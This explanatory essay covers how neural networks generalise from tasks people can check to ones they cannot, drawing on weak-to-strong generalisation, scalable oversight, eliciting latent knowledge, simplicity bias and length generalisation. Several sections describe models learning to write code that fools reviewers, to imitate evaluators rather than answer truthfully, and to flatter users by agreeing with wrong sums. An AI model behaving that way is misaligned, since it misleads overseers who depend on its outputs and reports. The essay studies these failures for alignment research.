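# How neural networks generalise from tasks people can check to tasks they cannot

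## What does it mean to generalise from tasks people can check to tasks they cannot?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the network gives the wanted outputs on a set of examples. Generalisation is how the network then behaves on cases outside that set. People can usually measure this by testing the network on new cases and marking its answers. In easy-to-hard generalisation, marking is difficult because people train the network on tasks where they can tell a good answer from a bad one, then use it on tasks where they can't.

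Suppose a company trains a model to write short programs, a page or two each, and pays experienced programmers to read every one and mark it good or bad. The model gets good at this. A customer then asks it for a program a million lines long. Nobody can read that and keep enough of it in mind to say whether it does what the customer asked and nothing else. The marks on the short programs don't show whether the habits the model learned from them, such as following the request and not hiding faults, carry over to the long one.

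OpenAI uses nearly this example on a page of research directions, except that its model also writes in a programming language it has devised itself. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) also describes a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Models can now do part of this. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun, a widely used JavaScript tool that Anthropic owns, from one programming language to another in 11 days. The change added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, asks how anyone reviews a change like that. In this case, the code was checked by a test suite with a million assertions and by further copies of Claude instructed to find fault with each piece of code. Every test passed before the merge, but 19 known regressions (things that used to work and stopped) still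 got through. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different in each. All 19 have since been fixed.

Reviewers struggle with smaller changes too. A firm that sells AI code review paid for a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

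### How people train a language model

The networks behind chatbots and coding assistants are trained in stages. The first produces a base model, which has only learned to predict large amounts of text. Given an instruction, it may continue writing as if the instruction were the start of a document. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples or rewards to shape how it behaves. In one form, learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt. Developers use these rankings to train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then use its scores to train the language model (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026).

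The supervisor is the source of the labels or rewards, such as a person, a smaller model, or a program that runs tests. The ground truth is the set of correct answers, whether or not the supervisor has them.

Generalisation works best when later cases resemble the training examples. A systematic difference between them is called a distribution shift, and nobody has a good account of which shifts do harm. Jan Leike, who in 2023 co-led OpenAI's work on controlling systems smarter than people, gave two examples in Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. OpenAI fine-tuned a model called InstructGPT almost entirely on English, and it also followed instructions in other languages, though it might respond to a German request for a summary with one in English. Training ChatGPT to refuse to help with crimes generalised much less reliably, since users found role-play prompts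 that got round it. Leike did not know why following instructions transferred better than refusing, and didn't think anyone else did.

In the same interview, Leike described the general problem as how to understand and improve a model's ability to generalise from easy tasks, which people can supervise, to "harder tasks that we struggle to supervise".

### Hard for whom?

In that statement, a task is "easy" if the supervisor can reliably tell right from wrong answers, and "hard" if not. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes easy from hard by people's ability to label the data correctly. Tasks can be hard in this sense even for experts. According to the same paper, PhD students and PhD holders can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics questions wrong.

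Questions that are easy for people are not necessarily easy for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of how difficult test questions are with records of which questions thousands of language models had answered correctly, and found that the two were mostly only weakly related. For example, one third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving (it speeds up). Two large models, both since overtaken, got this wrong but correctly answered a postgraduate question about depositing thin films with pulses of plasma.

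Problems arise when a model can easily do a task that people find hard to judge. If the model cannot yet do a task but people can judge the results, the usual training process works, because the supervisor sees the failure and continues training.

Whether people can check a task also depends on how much time they have, what tools they have, and how the model lays out its work. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes an experiment in which people had 45 seconds to judge whether a model's solution to a grade-school mathematics problem was right. As researchers continued training the model with rewards for correct answers, people became worse at telling its right solutions from its wrong ones. The mathematics was no harder than before, so the solutions had presumably become harder to follow.

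Calling a hard task "unsupervised" means only that it has no trustworthy labels. Elsewhere in machine learning, the word often means learning with no labels at all, which is a stricter condition. Here the easy tasks have labels, and people may have labelled some hard tasks too, but nobody can rely on those labels.

### Missing labels, wrong labels and labels for looking right

Discussions of the problem often group together situations that need different remedies. The company with the short programs could be in any of these situations.

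A developer might leave long programs out of training altogether. The labels are then all correct, but they cover only short programs. Burns and colleagues ran some experiments of this kind, which they class as covariate shift, a statistical term meaning that the questions change while the rule for answering them correctly stays the same. Such training doesn't push the model towards bad answers on long programs, but it doesn't rule them out either. The model could learn to write correct code or to write code that a reviewer will pass, and both rules earn the same marks as long as reviewers catch every fault. They earn different marks only on programs where reviewers miss faults, and the training set contains no such programs.

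The company might instead have its reviewers mark the long programs anyway and accept some mistakes. The training data would then include wrong marks on those programs, and the damage would depend on the pattern of the errors. Random errors tend to average out over many examples because no rule predicts them, but a model can learn and reproduce a consistent error. Burns and colleagues studied this risk by having small models label data for large ones.

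Labels that reward the appearance of success do more harm than labels with random mistakes. Reviewers who can't follow a long program may judge it by whether it runs, whether the comments are tidy and whether the demonstration works. Their mistakes then all favour whatever persuades them, and each round of training pushes the model further in that direction. Leike made this point about truth in the interview with Filan, saying that people rank an answer higher when it sounds true to them, so learning from human feedback trains a model to tell them what they already believe. Collecting more labels helps with random mistakes, but it makes this problem worse because the model learns in more detail what convinces people.

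A good result in one of these situations may not carry over to another. A model trained on correctly labelled short programs might handle long ones well, but still go wrong if long programs that reviewers had misjudged were added to its training. Burns and colleagues thought it unclear whether correct labels on easy tasks or faulty labels in general better represent the real problem. A company probably faces some mixture, if only because it doesn't know exactly where its reviewers stop being reliable.

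### Elicitation and teaching

One hopeful reason to expect that marking a model's short programs will produce good behaviour on long ones is that fine-tuning may have very little to teach. Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code should intuitively also have some grasp of whether that code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to get the model to report a judgement it can already form, without explaining how to judge a million lines. This is elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has rather than teaching it something new. Hase and colleagues hypothesise that their own results arise by the same mechanism, with easy examples drawing out what the base model has learned, however hard the questions that follow.

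In this argument, a model "knows" something only in the sense that some prompt or light training would get it to give the right answers. One way to test for such knowledge is to compare the model's performance with five worked examples in a prompt to its performance after fine-tuning on a full training set. Five examples can hardly teach a model much science, so if it does about as well with them as after fine-tuning, most of the ability must have been there beforehand. Burns and colleagues found this for their largest models on many language tasks. They caution that text resembling those tasks had probably appeared in the models' original training data, which would make the ability unusually easy to draw out. Sound judgements of million-line programs are much rarer in training data, so the ability to make them may be harder to draw out.

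The distinction also does not correspond cleanly to separate parts of the network. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against picturing fine-tuning as a thin filter over an untouched core, because fine-tuning changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills. A run meant only as elicitation may therefore also teach the model something new or damage what it already has.

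The difference still affects what to do next. If the model can't recognise a kind of fault, using the marks on short programs more cleverly probably won't help much, and people need a more capable model or some other check. If it can recognise the fault but doesn't report it, better fine-tuning might be enough. The two failures look the same to the customer, because in both the model passes a faulty program.

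### Scalable oversight

Another response is scalable oversight, which Leike, speaking to Filan, defined as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks. One model might criticise another's work, or break a large job into pieces small enough for a person to check. Using copies of Claude to find faults, as Sumner's project did, is also a form of scalable oversight, although those copies did most of the reviewing themselves.

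Relying on generalisation means leaving the hard tasks hard and counting on training on other tasks to carry over, whereas oversight tries to turn hard tasks into easy ones. According to OpenAI's page, if people can't reliably supervise a system on complex tasks, they will need it to generalise in the right way from their supervision on easier ones.

Leike's original plan, as his interview with Filan brought out, was never to depend on generalisation across a distribution shift, because in neural networks it "doesn't work so well" and researchers understand it poorly. People would use AI help to check a random sample of everything the model did, so the cases they didn't check would come from the same distribution as those they did. He slowly came round to the idea of relying on generalisation because he thought somebody might come to understand it well enough to say something meaningful about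 the unsupervised cases too.

People can oversee a task only if it has some structure they can use. Burns and colleagues mention tasks that can be split into smaller ones, and tasks where judging an answer is easier than producing it. Sumner had an unusual amount of this kind of structure, because the old version of Bun showed what the new one should do and its tests did not depend on the language it was written in. A customer who orders a new million-line program has no old version or existing tests to check it against.

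Generalisation doesn't need that structure, but it requires what Leike's essay *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* calls a "leap of faith", which Leike says he is not a fan of taking. The essay suggests combining the two approaches, for instance by training a model through oversight and then checking it against a reward model trained to generalise from human labels. Agreement between them would offer some reassurance but wouldn't be a real check, since both could make the same mistake.

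### The gap recovered

To measure any of this, researchers have to stage it. They take tasks whose answers they hold, keep some of those answers out of training, and bring them back afterwards to mark the result. The usual score is the share of the distance between a floor and a ceiling that the training method closes:

gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The result is the trained model's accuracy on the test. The ceiling is the accuracy the same model reaches when trained on the answers the experiment withheld. A score of 1 means the model did as well with the limited or faulty labels as it would have with the right ones, and 0 means it did no better than the floor.

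Researchers disagree about which score to use as the floor. Hase and colleagues use the model's own accuracy on the hard questions, with no fine-tuning and no examples, and call the resulting measure supervision gap recovered. Burns and colleagues use the weak supervisor's accuracy and call their measure performance gap recovered.

The choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model it supervises reaches 75% after training, with a ceiling of 80%. Measured from the supervisor's score, the gap recovered is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. If the strong model already scored 70% before training, the gap recovered from that baseline is only (75 − 70) / (80 − 70) = 0.50, because training added just five of the fifteen points by which the model beat its supervisor.

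Hase and colleagues chose their floor with this in mind, having seen untrained strong models do far better than trained weak ones. The choice of floor can even change the sign of the score. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that some strong models did worse after learning from much weaker supervisors than they had done with no fine-tuning. Such a model scores below zero if the floor is its own performance without fine-tuning, but it can score above zero if the floor is the weak supervisor's performance.

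Both versions of the score are relative, so neither measures how accurate the answers are. A model that gets only 30% of answers right scores a perfect 1 if the ceiling is also 30%. The score is also very sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the floor and ceiling are close together. With a floor of 78% and a ceiling of 80%, one percentage point of accuracy changes the score by 0.5.

Computing the ceiling also requires the ground truth, which nobody has for the million-line program. Burns and colleagues say so in a footnote, and disclose there that they checked their results against the true answers many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

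## Why can learning theory not predict what a network will do on the hard tasks?

A theory that predicted a network's behaviour from its training alone would let people predict how it would do on hard tasks without having the correct answers. Learning theory, the mathematics of when learning from examples works, offers guarantees about new cases, but most of them assume that the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples.

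*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) describes the usual guarantee. If the training and test cases are random draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them, a rule's error rate in training will be close to its error rate in the test. Similarly, a poll of randomly chosen French voters is a decent guide to how France will vote but a poor guide to how Germany will. The company can use marks on randomly chosen short programs to estimate how well its model writes short programs, but not how well it writes long ones, because the sample included none. This guarantee would have covered Leike's original plan, which was to check a random sample of everything a model did.

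### A bound for cases that differ

Ben-David and colleagues wanted a guarantee for situations such as a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then goes to a new user. They call the cases with labels the source and the new cases the target. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, they proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is how often the trained rule is wrong on cases like those in training. λ is the smallest sum of source and target error rates for any single rule the network could learn. The divergence measures how much the source and target differ, based on how often pairs of these rules disagree on each. Half the divergence is the largest gap, for any pair, between the rate of disagreement on the source and the rate on the target, so it lies between 0 and 1.

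The proof compares the trained rule with the best joint rule, which is the rule with the smallest total error on the source and target. The trained rule's error rate on the target is at most the best joint rule's error rate there plus the rate at which the two rules disagree there. By the definition of the divergence, that disagreement rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their error rates there. The trained rule's target error is therefore at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ, the sum of the best joint rule's errors on the source and target.

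The company's first problem is the divergence. The rules "always answer no" and "answer yes if the program is over a hundred pages" agree on every short program and disagree on every million-line one, so half the divergence is 1. The bound then allows the model to be wrong about every long program, so the company learns nothing new from it.

The guarantee is still weak when the two sets are harder to tell apart. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 90% of hard exam questions as hard and mistakes 10% of easy ones for hard. Half the divergence is then at least 0.8. For a model with a 2% error rate on the easy questions, the best possible guarantee is an error rate of no more than 82% on the hard ones, before adding λ, whereas tossing a coin on yes/no questions gives an error rate of about 50%.

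Calculating λ requires the right answers to the hard questions, which the company doesn't have. A big enough network can probably represent some rule that is right about both short and long programs, which would make λ close to zero. But a small λ only means that such a rule exists, and the company wants to know whether training will find it. A bigger network also tends to increase the divergence, because the more rules it can represent, the more likely it is that some pair of them separates the easy cases from the hard ones.

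A network can still do well when the bound on its error is too loose to be useful. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, object that bounds like this one guard against a worst case that never occurs, in which the true labels are as awkward as possible and the classifier scores exactly 0%. Their alternative covers only the classifier someone wants to use. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on the training cases and disagree with it as much as possible on the new, unlabelled ones. If the two still rarely disagree on the new cases, the first classifier's error there is probably low. In tests on 11 image datasets, leaving aside training methods designed to hide the difference between the training and new cases, the true error stayed within their limit 99% of the time, although the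 limit was off by 15 percentage points on average.

That result is much more useful, but Rosenfeld and Garg state that it assumes the true labels do not disagree with the classifier more than the critic does. They say nobody can bound the error without some assumption. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) proves a similar point by constructing a case in which the training data carry no information about the true test labels, so more training data never brings the error to zero.

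*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that logic alone doesn't connect unseen cases to seen ones. Anything that learns therefore needs an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some of the rules that fit the examples over others that fit equally well. What a network does on the hard tasks depends on this bias, which the training labels don't determine.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

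Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, built a thought experiment around two such rules. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI takes a complicated series of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal workings to answer people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough to follow, then rely on it for scenes they can't.

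Training might produce what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which translates what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms, or it might produce a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe. In simple scenes, both give the same answers. But if a thief fakes the camera picture so well that no viewer could notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it's safe.

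Suppose a network is trained on people's answers to 1,000 easy yes/no questions, and 98% of those answers are right. The rules "answer truly" and "answer as a person would" then differ only on the 20 questions that people got wrong. Answering as a person would matches all 1,000 training labels, while answering truly matches 980. Those 20 questions are the only evidence about which rule to learn, and they all favour imitating people.

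If people get only 55% of hard questions right, the two rules give different answers on the other 45%. A model that has learned to imitate people scores 55%, while one that has learned to answer truthfully is right whenever it knows the answer. If people also marked a further test on easy questions, the test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the imitator would score 100% and the truthful model 98%.

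(This supposes that the 20 mistakes are consistent ones, not random slips.)

Rosenfeld and Garg's critic also wouldn't show whether the model is truthful or an imitator. The rules these two models follow agree on 98% of the easy questions and disagree on 45% of the hard ones. A good enough critic would find that disagreement whichever rule the model had learned, so the company would get much the same warning in both cases.

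### Cleaning the labels

The obvious remedy is to remove the 20 mistakes. Its effect depends on how the company removes them and on whom the model might be imitating. Here the careful checkers get all 1,000 easy questions right.

| | Answer truly | Answer as ordinary people would | Answer as the careful checkers would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels matched | 980 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 |
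| Labels matched after discarding the 20 mistakes | 980 of 980 | 980 of 980 | 980 of 980 |
| Labels matched after the checkers correct the 20 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Hard questions right | All that the model knows | 55% | Perhaps more than 55%, but not all |

Correcting the mistakes is better than discarding them, because the 20 questions then count against imitating ordinary people. But telling the truth and saying what the checkers would say still fit the training data equally well, and the checkers will make mistakes on hard questions too. Christiano and colleagues find the same problem in the vault example, and say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce.

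The labels may also need to be almost free of errors. If a network needs 10,000 examples to learn the truthful rule, Christiano and colleagues estimate that the error rate must be well below 1 in 10,000. They suggest that an AI critic could point out possible errors in a label, so that people withhold judgement when they aren't sure. Training could also penalise an answer only when people are confident that some alternative is clearly better. And if a handful of labels causes the model to learn imitation instead, developers could try to find those labels and check them again. Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about reducing the errors enough, and think the tie is more likely to be the fundamental obstacle. They say that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the same problem earlier, worried more about the errors.

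A model could also combine truth and imitation, answering truthfully about anything short and as a person would about anything long. This rule fits the clean labels too, and a model could learn it because easy and hard tasks are so easy to tell apart.

### What could break the tie

Large networks do well on new cases of a familiar kind even where classical theory doesn't guarantee that they will. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys attempts to explain this and finds that they all appeal to a preference for simpler models among the many that fit the data perfectly. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses one piece of evidence for such a preference. Mingard and colleagues set a small network's parameters at random, without any training, and found that the resulting functions tended to be simple.

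A leaning towards simplicity helps only when the right rule is simple. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that networks generalise well on images because the functions they find fit the structure of images, and that calling those functions simple doesn't explain the success. What counts as simple also depends on the network's architecture. The survey describes an argument that the leaning comes from the ReLU, a standard component that turns negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and that the leaning suits images better than tables of data.

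How a network behaves on hard tasks also depends partly on chance. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) notes that two models can have similar accuracy on ordinary tests and behave quite differently outside them. Sometimes the models differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. In a small experiment reported in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model partly for agreeing with users' sums, right or wrong, while describing in each prompt how easily swayed the evaluator was. Then they told it that the evaluator couldn't be swayed at all. In six of nine runs, identical apart from the seed, the model adjusted its answers to the description and agreed with far fewer wrong sums, but in the other three it went on agreeing.

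*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives the best quantitative account of which rule a network learns. It treats learning as compression, and theorises that a network learns the rule that needs the fewest bits in total, counting both the bits that describe the rule and the bits that record how the labels depart from its predictions. The rule's description stays the same length however much data there is, while the record of departures grows with the number of examples. A network with little data should therefore learn a simple rule that fits roughly, and with more data it should switch to a complicated rule that fits better.

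They tested this by training networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The networks were meant to use the digit's shape, but they could also use its colour, which was easier but less reliable. Some versions added a small watermark, which was the most reliable cue in training but required memorising many patterns. With few examples the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. Where there were watermarks, networks given enough data then switched from shape to the watermarks, which would mislead them on images from elsewhere. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

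The same arithmetic applies to the 1,000 easy questions. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the truthful rule needs about 0.14 bits per label to record the exceptions, or 141 bits in all. Imitation needs none, so it wins unless its description is at least 141 bits longer than that of the truthful rule. With 100,000 labels of the same quality, the figure rises to about 14,000 bits. Collecting more labels therefore makes imitation more likely, just as adding more images led the networks to use the watermarks. With clean labels, neither rule has exceptions to record, so the rule with the shorter description wins however many labels there are.

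Nobody knows those description lengths for truth and imitation in a language model. Marty and colleagues estimated theirs by scrambling every feature but one and measuring how quickly a network learned from what was left. This is straightforward with colours and watermarks, but much harder with truth and human opinion, which agree in most of the available data. They also trained their networks from scratch. A base model has already learned a great deal, and they suggest that this makes complicated rules easier to learn in fine-tuning. Which rules become easier would depend on what the base model already represents strongly, and researchers have begun to test this with competing features.

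Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried to set the leaning deliberately, in models of up to 110 billion parameters. The task was to choose one of five ships for a trading run. Before fine-tuning, some copies of a model trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and others trained on documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter. All the copies were then fine-tuned on the same 8,192 examples, which could not settle which rule to follow because profit and the charter always favoured the same ship. In tests where the two conflicted, the copies trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and those trained on the profit documents chose by profit 92% of the time.

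Baines and colleagues undid this by replacing just 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the copies that had read about the charter, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the others. In conversation, the charter copies still endorsed the charter about as much as before. The example of the 1,000 questions also had 2% wrong labels. Following a charter isn't the same as telling the truth, so the numbers may not carry over, but the experiment shows that a small, consistent minority of examples can outweigh a strong prior leaning.

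The training method also mattered. In a smaller model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% after fine-tuning on worked examples. After reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and is rewarded for good ones, they raised it by only 8%, and the model mostly chose profit. Versions that reasoned in writing first sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the profitable ship.

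### Is truth or imitation simpler?

When the labels are clean, what a network does on the hard tasks depends a lot on which rule is simpler for that network. Christiano and colleagues worked through arguments for each rule being the simpler one.

The argument for truth is that answering truthfully requires less learning and less computation than imitating a person. To predict what the camera will show, a capable model must already compute what happens to the diamond. Answering truthfully then only requires linking the human word "diamond" to the right part of that computation. Imitation requires learning a person's whole picture of the world, including how people reason from what they see, even if every question is about diamonds. It also requires computing how a person would reason about every scene, while truthful answers can reuse the model's existing computation, and this difference in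 computation could grow as models get bigger.

Human error strengthens the case, because people make many kinds of mistakes and a model that imitates them has to reproduce them all. Harris and colleagues describe the resulting hope that, if feedback comes close enough to encouraging the intended behaviour, that behaviour will be the simplest fit to the feedback, and the model will correct its supervisors' mistakes. As support, they cite experiments by Burns and colleagues in which strong models outperformed their weak supervisors.

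Imitating a human observer can become simpler than translating the model's concepts into human ones, because people's picture of the world doesn't get more complicated when the model does. If the model uses concepts that people don't, finding "the diamond" in its workings may take a very long description. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents a room as molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each step makes it harder to specify which pattern counts as a person, until imitating a human observer is simpler. They admit that the example isn't realistic, but they think translation could already be quite complex for existing networks.

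Early training teaches a language model to predict what people write, so it probably already has a good model of human opinion that fine-tuning can use. Christiano and colleagues think this kind of reuse is almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter train together, although they prefer to study the harder case without it. The model also doesn't have to imitate people completely. Harris and colleagues give sycophancy as an example of a simple rule that fits a lot of flawed feedback. The rule "agree with whatever the user seems to think" is much shorter than a full account of human psychology.

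Penalising slow answers is meant to favour the translator, which needs less computation, but it doesn't reliably produce truthful answers. Suppose a thief rigs the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, viewers will believe the diamond is safe, whether or not the thief later takes it. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly can stop at that point and report what viewers will believe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can earn that reward too, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a viewer would find believable.

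These counterexamples show that imitation could win, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however the network works internally, so they rejected any proposal that could plausibly fail. They still found it plausible that simply training on easy questions would produce a truthful reporter. The case for expecting truthful answers looks strongest where a model's concepts resemble people's and the labels contain almost no consistent mistakes. It gets weaker as models use more concepts that people lack, which is also where people most need the answers.

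Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters, with different data and different penalties, if they had to deal with a powerful system at short notice. They would treat an action as suspect if any of them reported tampering. The method relies on the labels fitting more than one rule, since reporters that have learned different rules will disagree on some hard cases. It fails if all the reporters have learned to imitate people.

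## When do networks trained on small problems solve larger ones?

Mazes, sums and similar puzzles make this kind of generalisation much easier to measure. The experimenter knows the correct rule, so they can check answers to puzzles of any size. Difficulty can be expressed as a number, such as the width of a maze or the number of digits to add. The experimenter can therefore train a network only on small puzzles, then test it on larger ones to find the size at which it starts to make mistakes.

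### One block, run for longer

A person who can solve a small maze can solve a big one by searching in the same way for longer. An ordinary network can't do this, because it passes every input through a fixed series of layers, each with its own parameters. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) used recurrent networks, in which one block of four layers takes its own output as its next input. Since every pass uses the same parameters, they could add passes after training without changing anything else.

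In one task, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and works out, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 32-bit strings and tested them on longer ones. At equal depth, recurrent networks solved 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings, and ordinary networks solved 22% to 25%. With extra passes, the recurrent networks solved over 90% of the longer strings. They worked out the early answers first and moved along the string, much as a simple hand-written program would.

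Networks trained on 9×9 mazes with 20 passes solved about half of 13×13 mazes, and running them for five more passes raised this to over 70%. Extra passes helped only modestly on chess puzzles. Those puzzles were rated for difficulty by how human players had done on them, and Schwarzschild and colleagues weren't sure that puzzles people find harder need more computation.

### Overthinking

Running the block for as long as possible doesn't work. In one of the mazes, the network had the right path after seven passes, but by the ninth a few squares were wrong again. Bansal, Emam and colleagues called this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) and found that accuracy could collapse entirely after many passes.

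Bansal and colleagues made two changes. First, they fed the original problem back in at every pass, which they call recall. The earlier networks received the problem only at the start, so they could not recover information lost if small distortions built up over hundreds of passes. Second, they ran the block for a random number of passes, then trained it to improve the partial solution over another random number of passes. They suspected that training with a fixed number lets a network learn steps that work only on a particular pass, such as the fifth.

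With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings got 97% of 512-bit strings right after about 200 passes, while the earlier design got none right. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes with both changes and 83% with recall alone. Every version without recall failed. The networks with both changes also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201×201, and in 20 of the 26 failures only one of the 166,464 pixels was wrong.

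These networks seem to reach a fixed point, a state that further passes leave almost unchanged. When Bansal and colleagues replaced a network's internal state with the state from a different maze, the network returned to solving the maze it was given. Nobody has to choose when to stop such a network. This matters on hard tasks because people would otherwise need the right answers to choose the best stopping point.

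### Why transformers fail on longer inputs

Most language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text can use information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. They often fail on inputs only slightly longer than those they were trained on, and making them larger doesn't fix this by itself. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones.

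One cause of failure on longer inputs is position encoding, the numbers that mark each symbol's place. A network that learns a separate code for each position never learns the codes for positions beyond its longest training input. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) reports on small transformers that learned to output the symbol three places back, using training strings of up to 16 symbols. On strings of 48 symbols, the version with a separate code for each position was right 37% of the time, close to the third of positions that training had covered. A version that encodes the distance between symbols stayed at 100%.

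A transformer can also learn a shortcut that works only on examples like those in training. In 381 + 619, a carry runs through every digit, but random sums rarely have long carries, so a network can do well on them with a rule that considers only a few neighbouring digits. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023), transformers trained on ordinary addition, with labels marking matching digits, solved longer random sums but failed on longer sums with long carries. A test on random sums alone would have missed this failure. Transformers trained on a balanced mix of carry lengths also solved the longer sums with long carries.

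Errors also accumulate with length. A transformer writes an answer one symbol at a time, using its earlier output to produce each new symbol. If it gets each digit right 99.9% of the time, it gets about 90% of 100-digit answers entirely right. Small inaccuracies in attention can grow with length too. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) examines retrieving the symbol at a given position, a task where part of the error in the attention scores grows with the square of the position. Average accuracy was 60% at ten times the training length. Changing the network so that this part of the error no longer grew with input length raised accuracy to 85%.

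### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict which tasks a transformer will solve at larger sizes than it was trained on. They suggest that a transformer tends to learn the shortest program that fits its training data. This resembles Marty and colleagues' account of learning as compression, but Zhou and colleagues measure length in RASP-L, a small programming language limited to operations that transformers can easily represent and learn. RASP-L has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't, for instance, calculate the midpoint of the input.

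According to the conjecture, a transformer that has fully learned its training task will probably handle longer inputs under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, the task must have a short RASP-L program, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths.

Zhou and colleagues tested seven tasks.

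| Task | Simple RASP-L program found? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Trained up to length 50, nearly perfect at 100 |
| Find the most frequent of 52 symbols | Yes | Trained up to length 10, median accuracy 50% at 60 |
| Copy a string with no repeated symbols | Yes | Trained up to length 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Trained up to length 35, strong at 50 |
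| Copy a string made of two symbols | No | Failed |
| Add two numbers | No | No better than chance with five extra symbols |
| Decide whether the number of 1s is odd or even (parity) | No | No better than chance with five extra symbols |

They also used the conjecture to change how well networks generalised, which is better evidence for it than a match across seven tasks. Writing sums with the last digit first, and labelling matching digits, allows a short program for addition. Most networks trained this way on sums of more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. Parity became learnable when the network wrote down a running answer after each 1. But finding the most frequent symbol takes a more complicated program when the steps are written out, and writing them out lowered accuracy on longer inputs.

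One weakness of the conjecture was that failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) used C-RASP, a more precisely defined relative of the language. They proved that an idealised learner, which fits all the short inputs and prefers simple transformers, will eventually generalise to longer inputs on any task that has a C-RASP program. They also tested real transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 sets of strings defined by simple rules. C-RASP programs existed for 13 of the 17 sets, and the transformers succeeded on those and failed on the other four. They trained the transformers on lengths up to 50 and ran the final test on lengths from 101 to 150, but they chose the training settings by checking performance up to length 100. The company from the first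 section couldn't do that with its long programs.

The training inputs may also need to be very long. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can take a limit on the size of a C-RASP program and calculate how long the training inputs must be to guarantee that a learner finds the program. If the transformer computes with fixed precision, as real ones do, the required length can be bounded, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program.

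An apparent counterexample was limited parity, where the string never contains more than, say, 50 of the symbols to be counted. It has a C-RASP program, yet transformers still fail on it. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this failure by the number of training examples needed. Their bound on that number grows exponentially with the limit for limited parity, but much more slowly for checking whether a count exceeds the limit. In their experiments, transformers generalised to longer strings much better on the checking task.

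The theory now predicts success and failure well on artificial tasks, but using it requires someone to write the correct rule as a program, which nobody can do for a criterion like "this code does what the customer asked".

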